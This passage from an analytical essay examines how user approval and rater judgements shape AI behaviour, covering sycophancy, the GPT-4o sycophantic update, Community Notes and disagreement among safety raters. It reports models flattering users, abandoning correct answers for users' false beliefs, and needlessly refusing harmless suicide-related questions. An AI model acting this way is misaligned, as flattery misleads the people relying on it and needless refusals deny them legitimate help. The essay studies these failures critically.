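The Goodreads data contain many books that make factual claims. When Rosenbusch and Korthals left out non-fiction, audiobooks and image content, 26,160 of the 49,674 books remained, but the variance shares hardly changed. They don't report separate figures for non-fiction. If its ratings had followed a very different pattern, removing it would probably have changed the results more.

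Non-fiction may therefore divide readers about as much as fiction does, but this is not evidence of how accurate it is. A books' share of 3.53% is compatible with all or none of the non-fiction on Goodreads being accurate. If a publisher replaced the statistics in a popular diet book with false ones that no reader would notice, the book would be wrong, but its ratings and the variance shares would stay the same. Similarly, disagreement among readers about whether a history of the Somme is gripping is no reason to doubt its dates.

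The weak perspectivist's comparison with measuring a table works better for facts, because researchers can check many factual claims against stronger evidence, such as a clinical trial or an archive, much as they could remeasure a table with a better ruler. Khurana and colleagues call an input polyphonic if it allows several valid perspectives and monophonic if it has one valid answer. A model can answer a monophonic question without working out who would disagree.

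### Votes for a false answer

An invented example shows how approval can favour a false answer. Suppose 60% of users believe a myth about a drug. Users approve of an answer 90% of the time when it fits what they already believe, and 50% of the time when it doesn't. The approval rates are then

true answer: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66%

false answer: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%

Collecting more votes only makes the false answer's lead more certain. A system that maximises average approval gives everyone the false answer. One that maximises each user's own approval gives it to the 60% who believe the myth and gives the true answer to the rest. This sycophancy misleads fewer people, but they are the ones who most needed the correction, and it misleads more of them as the system gets better at recognising who believes the myth.

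### The GPT-4o update

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

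OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A weighted sum can fail in this way, as in the warfarin example.

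The tests before launch had much the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on all three, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because the user results were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

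OpenAI published no weights or test scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the buttons contributed compared with the other changes. But the episode shows that whether a score is personal is a separate question from how heavily it counts approval. The trouble came from counting approval too heavily while training one default model for everybody, and a personal score can have the same problem.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A reader's later judgement of a novel is often better than the first, but a later judgement of a factual answer helps only if the user eventually discovers the mistake. A user who never does may stay satisfied for years.

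OpenAI also promised more personalisation, since no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Personalisation is reasonable for personality and tone. However, OpenAI acknowledged in its longer explanation that a model's memory of a user has sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

### Advice that people prefer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people rate flattering advice about personal conflicts more highly. They first found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had ruled against every poster, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

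Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In the first two, people imagined being in one of the forum's dilemmas and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Those who got sycophantic replies felt 43% and 62% more in the right in the imagined dilemmas, and 25% more in the live conversations. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

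Yet they rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who used these ratings as a target would train the model to give the worse advice.

Asking users whether a model is objective, rather than whether they like its answers, might not reveal sycophancy. According to Stanford's report on the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models equally objective. The models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. When one user admitted to pretending to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, the model praised the wish to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution".

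These experiments judge advice by the forum's verdict because nobody can look up who was at fault in a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum may reflect the norms of a particular population. They also had no neutral condition, so their results show that people prefer endorsement to disapproval, but not how people would rate a reply that took neither side. To test whether models give up accuracy as well as good judgement, researchers need questions with known answers.

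### False beliefs in the question

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked three Chinese models (Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite) 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches. They asked each question first on its own and then with a statement of the user's belief, such as "I believe the answer is No". The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and each was tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. When the user's belief was false, the proportion of correct answers fell in five of the six combinations of model and reasoning setting, by up to 5.2 percentage points.

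Without reasoning, DeepSeek's overall accuracy fell by no more than 5.2 points, even though it changed 12.1% of its originally correct answers to the user's false one and another 18.4% to "uncertain". Many other answers must therefore have become correct, so some of the changes in both directions may be ordinary variation between runs.

Reasoning made all three models less likely to switch from a correct answer to uncertainty. But when a model was initially uncertain, reasoning made it more likely to adopt the user's false belief, which Qwen did in 56.1% of such cases. Telling the models to judge the facts independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but didn't help the other two models' accuracy. Sometimes the instruction only replaced agreement with uncertainty, so the user still didn't get an answer that the model could have given.

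Approval-seeking may not fully explain sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often move towards an answer asserted in the prompt even when it isn't presented as the user's belief. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, the models sided more often with the source. Some apparent flattery may therefore come from giving too much weight to whatever the prompt contains. The paper also warns that suppressing sycophancy could make models less responsive to context. That would be a serious loss, because a patient who mentions a penicillin allergy should get a different answer from one who doesn't. Whichever explanation is right, a user who holds the false belief is unlikely to notice the error and mark the answer down.

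### Community Notes and the common term

X's Community Notes also relies on users' approval, but it tries to keep only the part that people with different viewpoints share. Volunteers write short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X uses these ratings to decide which notes to show publicly. *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's original name, describes the model. It predicts rater u's rating of note n as

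r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

This is almost the same model that recommenders use for books and films. Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's appeal to raters of every viewpoint. The product f_u × f_n plays the role of private taste, using a single factor, and is large when rater and note share a viewpoint. The system finds whichever division best accounts for differences in how people vote, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, and X doesn't label anyone as left or right.

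To please each user, a recommender would rank notes by i_n + f_u × f_n, as an extreme perspectivist would recommend for books. Community Notes instead publishes notes based on i_n, leaving out the viewpoint term f_u × f_n. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note must currently have an i_n of at least 0.40, the same threshold as in 2022, and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass other checks, such as having enough more helpful ratings than unhelpful ones.

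In the invented example below, raters in camp A have an f_u of 1, raters in camp B have an f_u of −1, and μ + i_u is 0.4 for all raters.

| Subject of the note | Average rating, camp A | Average rating, camp B | i_n | f_n | Clears both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket scam | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Election claim | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | No |

If nine out of ten raters belong to camp A, the election note's rating averages 0.92, above the scam note's 0.90. A personal score would also put the election note first for everyone in camp A. The common term puts the scam note first regardless of how many raters each camp has.

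Real notes have a limited number of ratings, so X builds caution into the estimates. The fitting procedure penalises large intercepts, such as i_n, five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors. When a note's support comes mainly from one side, the model therefore tends to attribute it to viewpoint. The penalty also shrinks i_n towards zero, much as recommenders do for films with few ratings. Laprevotte expresses this as

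i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings and r̄ is their average after subtracting the other terms. A note with an r̄ of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Disagreement is only one reason. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were waiting for more ratings and had passed every core check except the threshold for i_n. About a third had a high enough r̄ but too few ratings.

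### Accuracy of the published notes

The evidence is mixed on whether notes approved by both camps are accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), an automated check of health notes that users had rated helpful disagreed with the users about correctness for 14.0% of the notes and about relevance for 11.7%. Two experts then reviewed 89 notes that the check had classed as relevant but incorrect. They found misread sources, overgeneralisations and claims that the cited source did not support. A claim can be true even if its source doesn't support it, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

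*Fact-check?* (2026) compares the notes with verdicts from Grok, X's chatbot, on posts that people had asked it to check. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Two stages of selection produced the difference:

| | Posts judged false | Posts judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on which someone wrote a critical note | 25.4% | 10.0% |
| Of those, posts on which X displayed one | 27.5% | 15.5% |
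| "Helpful" share of ratings for critical notes | 54.7% | 47.8% |

The writers separated the two kinds of post more than the raters did, since the ratio is about 2.5 in the first row and 1.8 in the second. Raw approval, in the third row, barely separates them. The publication rule separates them better, although any cut-off can turn a small difference in averages into a larger one. Grok can also make mistakes. More than a third of the displayed notes on posts it considered true added context or corrected details without disputing the main claim, so those notes weren't necessarily mistaken.

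The system is therefore fairly selective, but even by Grok's assessments, 93% of the false posts had no displayed note.

### Agreement that is still not truth

The myth about the drug shows why agreement across viewpoints can't guarantee accuracy. Suppose one camp is the people who believe the myth and the other is everyone else. In the first camp, 50% approve of the true answer and 90% approve of the false one. In the second, those figures are reversed. Both answers average 70% across the two camps, so both get the same common term. The method stops the larger camp from winning by numbers, but it can't identify the true answer unless some believers respond to the evidence against their own side. If both camps believed the myth, a note repeating it could pass easily.

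Such cases may be uncommon in at least some fields. *Community Notes* (2025) cites research suggesting that notes rated helpful there tend to be accurate. But raters may also reward the wrong things. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), they disproportionately mark opinion-driven notes as helpful.

In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that X also uses consensus to decide whom to trust. In September 2022, X began basing permission to write notes on how often a person's ratings matched a note's eventual status. The smaller camp's share of raters then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and the viewpoint term dropped from 0.79 to 0.53.

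Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that members of the minority began to anticipate the majority's verdict. Raters becoming fairer could also produce these figures, but it would less easily explain why people who had been rating before the change shifted further than newcomers, or why controversial posts attracted relatively fewer notes afterwards. If minority raters did anticipate the majority, their ratings have become less independent, and adding more of them helps less, as when people copy each other's measurements of a table.

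Their alternative would give more influence to raters whose judgements are consistent after the model adjusts for leniency and viewpoint, even if those raters often disagree with the majority. It predicts new ratings better than X's method and would remove the incentive to conform, but it still predicts only what people will approve.

### Experts and the user's share

Experts can check claims against evidence that most users don't have, but they don't always agree. In the research that Rosenbusch and Korthals review, experts agree more closely about news sites than about scientific manuscripts. One likely reason is that a news site has a record of true and false stories, whereas a manuscript reviewer also has to guess whether a new result will prove important. Reviewers can therefore disagree about a manuscript even though its calculations are either right or wrong.

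Rating a medical answer involves judging both its accuracy and what it should include. Two doctors might agree on everything known about warfarin and ibuprofen and still disagree about whether a reply should list rare complications or tell the patient to visit a clinic. If each gave the reply a single mark out of ten, their disagreement would look like uncertainty about the drugs. Asking them about each claim separately would show where they differ, and a system could then hold the agreed facts fixed.

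Some qualities of a factual answer, other than its accuracy, are for the user to decide. A nurse may want the mechanism and the exact doses, while a patient with a sore knee may only want to know what to take instead. Approval is good evidence about relevance, level of detail and tone, much as it is for a novel. OpenAI still considers the thumbs-down button useful because a press usually means that something went wrong. But it is a mistake to use approval to judge accuracy, and Google's search raters avoid this by scoring quality and usefulness on separate scales.

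Tone, at least, seems fairly safe to leave to the user. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the style of the replies as well as their content, making some warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Replies that endorsed participants' behaviour made them feel more right and less willing to make amends, but style had no significant effect on either.

But a change in tone can also change what an answer claims. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a model changes a correct answer to "uncertain", this may resemble the way people hedge to avoid embarrassing someone. A system trained on the reactions of a user who hates contradiction could learn to call a settled question open, and the user might see this as politeness. The common standard therefore has to cover both the facts an answer states and how confidently it states them.

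## Safety-relevant outputs and disagreement about harm

An accurate answer can still do harm. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to work out where his former partner now lives, using photographs she has posted online. If the chatbot names the right street, the man is delighted, but the answer may put her in danger, and nobody asks her to rate it.

### Harm to people who give no rating

The man's personal score doesn't account for his former partner's safety. Averaging all users' scores doesn't help, because she may not use the chatbot and, even if she does, would never see this conversation. Recommending novels rarely raises this problem, because a bad recommendation mostly wastes the reader's own time.

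Collecting more feedback from the same users would not fill the gap. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 survey reports of such harm, coded for both self-harm and harm to others. Ninety of the reports came from someone other than the chatbot's user. These reports can't show how common the harms are, but they can include people who had no way to rate the chatbot's responses.

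### Users who want the harmful thing

A woman with an eating disorder asks for a diet of 500 calories a day and for encouragement to stick to it. She knows that this is far too little food, so correcting her beliefs would change nothing. A system that aims for her approval would write the diet and encourage her. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, built test messages around risks like this one. A user could ask for and welcome any of the harmful responses on their list, which include reinforcing a distorted body image, encouraging manic behaviour and supporting continued substance use.

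As with a long novel, a later judgement might be a better target, if the woman recovers and is glad that the chatbot refused. But people who come to serious harm may never give a later rating, so most of the later ratings will come from people for whom things went well.

A user's wish to do something risky is not in itself a reason to refuse to help. An adult who asks how to train for a dangerous climb may accept the danger as part of something they value. The case for overriding a wish is stronger when the wish comes from an illness or a crisis and is likely to pass, though a chatbot often can't tell whether this is so.

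### Rare failures in an average

An average rating would be a poor guide to safety even if users recognised every dangerous answer and marked it down. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines might have two versions. Version A replies at once, which users like. Version B asks about other medicines first, which users find slightly tedious. Users give every dangerous failure 1 out of 10. In the last row, harm is measured in rating points, and each failure is assumed to be as bad as lowering the ratings of 10,000 conversations by one point each.

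| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating when nothing goes wrong | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Dangerous failures per million conversations | 1,000 | 10 |
| Average rating overall | 8.99 | 8.50 |
| Expected harm per conversation | 10 | 0.1 |

Version A has the higher average and does 100 times as much harm. Its failures hardly affect the average because the scale stops at 1. Each failure can lower a rating by at most eight points, so 1,000 failures in a million conversations lower the average by only 0.008. The result doesn't depend on the figure of 10,000. Version A leads by 0.49 points and fails in 0.099% more conversations, so version B is better as long as one failure is worse than losing about 500 points (0.49/0.00099). Most people would accept far more than 500 slightly tedious conversations to avoid one case of internal bleeding.

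Such failures are also hard to find by sampling. A developer who tests version A on 1,000 ordinary conversations has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. To be 95% confident that version B fails less than once in 100,000 conversations, the developer would need about 300,000 in a row without a failure.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show that a high average score can hide inconsistent answers, even on easy questions. They tested 18 models on 544 questions, grouped into families of four close variants. One question asked how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they answered every variant correctly on every try in only 85.8% of families on average.

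Miscounting mugs hurts nobody, and everyday failure rates should be lower because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. The gap between the two figures still matters for safety, because a person who acts on one wrong answer about a medicine gets no benefit from the 97 right answers that other people received.

### Disagreement among safety raters

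An extreme perspectivist can reply that a common limit on harm assumes people agree about what is harmful, and they disagree about that too. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides good evidence of this disagreement. It reports safety ratings for two sets of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the first set, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the second, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations. Most safety labelling uses only three to five raters per conversation.

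After the researchers removed 19 unreliable raters from the second group, just over 60% of its ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions, which ranged from whether the chatbot had given dangerous instructions to whether it had promoted a brand. Some of the disagreement may therefore be more about whether the chatbot behaved properly than about whether it was dangerous.

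In one conversation from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Sixteen of 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 9 of 25 White raters. Across all 1,340 conversations, though, race made a clear difference to the ratings only in combination with gender. South Asian women were considerably more likely than White raters to see a problem, and East Asian women were less likely.

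Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, had 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images, with roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers simulated panels of five, the South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images for bias that panels of everyone else would pass, or about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category. The researchers had favoured images that divided earlier raters, so a random sample would probably divide people less.

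In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100. Features of the request, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variance in ratings. The raters' measured traits explained 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. People who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

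This looks like the reverse of the Goodreads result, where books explained very little, partly because the requests ranged from mild to appalling, whereas publishers had already rejected the worst manuscripts. Traits such as education also capture only some of the differences between raters. Given 100 of a person's ratings, GPT-4.1 predicted their ratings of other requests with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it was given average ratings instead.

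So a system can learn what a particular person considers harmful, and for some kinds of harm it should use that knowledge. If an image distresses one viewer but not another, the harm is largely the viewer's reaction, and a personal filter is the obvious remedy. This reasoning doesn't apply to injuries that happen regardless of what the user thinks of them. One example that Li and colleagues gave their raters for the top of the scale was a request for help trafficking children across borders. Even a perfect prediction that a trafficker will see nothing wrong with that request doesn't justify granting it.

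Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found an image and, separately, how harmful others would find it. Groups differed less on the second question. The probability that a randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater was 0.57 for harm to themselves and 0.53 for harm to others, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The gap may be smaller because the second question asked raters to guess other people's opinions, and guesses about the same public should be more alike than personal reactions. The result is therefore only weak evidence that people agree more about harm to third parties.

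### Facts, values and carelessness

Two people can disagree about whether an answer is safe for quite different reasons. The expected harm of an answer is

probability of the harm × how bad the harm is

A disagreement about the first term is factual and could in principle be settled by evidence, while a disagreement about the second, or about how much expected harm is acceptable, concerns values. Raters in *PluriHarms* were divided over a request that asked what objects the academic literature on self-harm mentions most often. One rater may think that many of the people who ask this are at risk. Another may agree about how many are at risk but care more about researchers' and nurses' access to information. Either kind of disagreement would produce the same spread of ratings.

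Raters don't always separate the severity of a possible harm from its likelihood, even when asked to rate each one. Jafari and colleagues gave three psychiatrists 90 minutes of training, then had them rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health on five-point scales. Their ratings for severity and likelihood correlated at 0.91, so they barely distinguished the two. The psychiatrists may also have had little evidence to draw on. The researchers cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

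Interviews with the psychiatrists showed that they disagreed about values. One gave a reply high marks for boundaries only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 for boundaries, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Evidence about how users respond to such reminders might reduce the disagreement, but it couldn't fully settle what role an AI should have in someone's care.

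Some disagreement comes from careless raters, and a developer can learn nothing about harm from it. Aroyo and colleagues excluded raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, and checked their answers by hand before removing anyone. The manual check matters because sincere dissenters also disagree unusually often. Repeating some of the questions would catch raters who answer at random, but not those who always click "safe".

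### Risks that depend on the user

Even if everyone agreed about values, one answer could be safe for one person and dangerous for another. A healthy adult can usually skip breakfast before a blood test, but someone who injects insulin may need different instructions. For a teenager with an eating disorder, advice on fasting carries a further risk. The rule of choosing the best personal score within common limits therefore needs a safety test that takes the user into account. Let h(y, u) be the expected harm, to anyone, of giving output y to user u. The test is then

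h(y, u) ≤ H

where the limit H is the same for everybody. A pharmacist who gives a child a smaller dose than an adult is not applying a different standard of safety. The test uses personal information, as a personal score does, but only to estimate a risk. How much the user would like the answer has no effect on whether it passes.

People may not want to tell a company about an illness, and a system that guesses about it from their messages will sometimes be wrong. Jafari and colleagues point out that clinicians can draw on a patient's posture, body language and long-term history, whereas a language model has only text.

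California has written some of these differences into law. Senate Bill 243, as enacted in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. These reminders aren't required for a 14-year-old who the operator believes is an adult.

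*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that models tended to withdraw from users who revealed risk factors for suicide during a conversation. A chatbot can therefore detect a risk correctly and still give the person less help than before.

### Setting a limit when raters disagree

Somebody has to choose H and decide which outputs exceed it. A limit can fail by allowing something harmful or by refusing something harmless. If a missed harm costs M and a needless refusal costs R, and p is the probability that an output is harmful, then refusing is the better choice when

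p > R / (R + M)

If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the system should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. A threshold of 50% makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. Of four common ways to set the threshold, some tend to make it too strict and others too lenient.

| Who or what sets the limit | Harm it tends to miss | What it tends to refuse needlessly |
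|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harm that mainly affects a minority, or that only specialists recognise | Little, except what most people find distasteful |
| The most worried group | Harm that no group of raters recognises | Anything that alarms one group, sometimes by chance |
| Expert judgement | Harm outside the experts' training or experience | Whatever the strictest expert rejects, if one expert can veto |
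| A public rule | Cases that its authors did not foresee | Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones |

A trust-and-safety expert labelled all 350 of the American DICES conversations, which gives some idea of the errors a majority vote could make. The expert and the majority disagreed about 34% of them. Only the expert saw a problem in 30% (about 105), and only the majority did in 4% (about 14). If the expert was always right, a majority vote would have missed about 105 unsafe conversations and blocked about 14 safe ones. But the expert would have blocked those 105 needlessly if the majority was right. Trust-and-safety experts also define the guidelines for these evaluations, so some of the 105 may have broken a company policy without endangering anyone.

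The result of a majority vote also depends on who the raters are. In the lynching conversation, 61 of the 104 raters (59%) called the reply unsafe, so a majority vote would have blocked it. If the pool had nine White raters for every Black rater, and each group objected at the same rate as before, only 39% would have called it unsafe and it would have passed.

Deferring to the most worried group protects minorities from being outvoted, but it is unreliable when each group has few raters. Suppose that 30% of people in every group consider a reply unsafe, so the groups don't differ. If five people from each of 30 groups rate it, there is a 99.5% chance that a majority of the raters in at least one group will call it unsafe. With 25 raters per group, the chance is still about 41%. A developer using this method needs many raters in each group and a reason to think that the group has relevant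 experience of the harm.

Expert ratings depend heavily on which expert gives them. A rater's overall leniency doesn't change how they rank replies, but it does change which replies reach a pass mark. If replies had needed a 3 for boundaries to pass, the strictest of the three psychiatrists would have rejected at least 92% of them and the most lenient would have rejected none. When one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another gives a 2, the average of 3 matches neither one's view of what a good reply needs.

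The psychiatrists disagreed less on most other scales. Overall, their ratings were typically about half a point from their average. They disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but only by 0.14 points. A narrower question can also produce a usable standard. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians and an AI judge used the same rubric to rate how chatbots handle suicide risk, and the judge matched the clinicians' consensus in the vast majority of cases.

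People can read a public rule in advance and argue about it, but it covers only what its writers thought of. Of the images that Rastogi and colleagues used, raters trained on a written safety policy had called 24% unsafe. They missed many of the images involving bias that the more diverse raters flagged, but far fewer of the sexually explicit ones. The comparison may exaggerate the misses, because each diverse rater scored harm to self and harm to others separately, and only the higher score counted.

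Rules that restrict answers by topic also block harmless questions about that topic. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports research in which Gemini gave no direct answer when asked how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. ChatGPT declined to say which online resources were best for someone having suicidal thoughts.

These methods can be combined. Specialists are best placed to estimate how likely an injury is, but the people who would suffer it should have a large say in how much risk is acceptable. A published rule can then record the decision so that users and critics can challenge it. Whoever sets the limit should also consider the risks of refusing. One of the psychiatrists warned that a reply can be safe but so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. A needless refusal may be dangerous for someone looking for help with suicidal thoughts.
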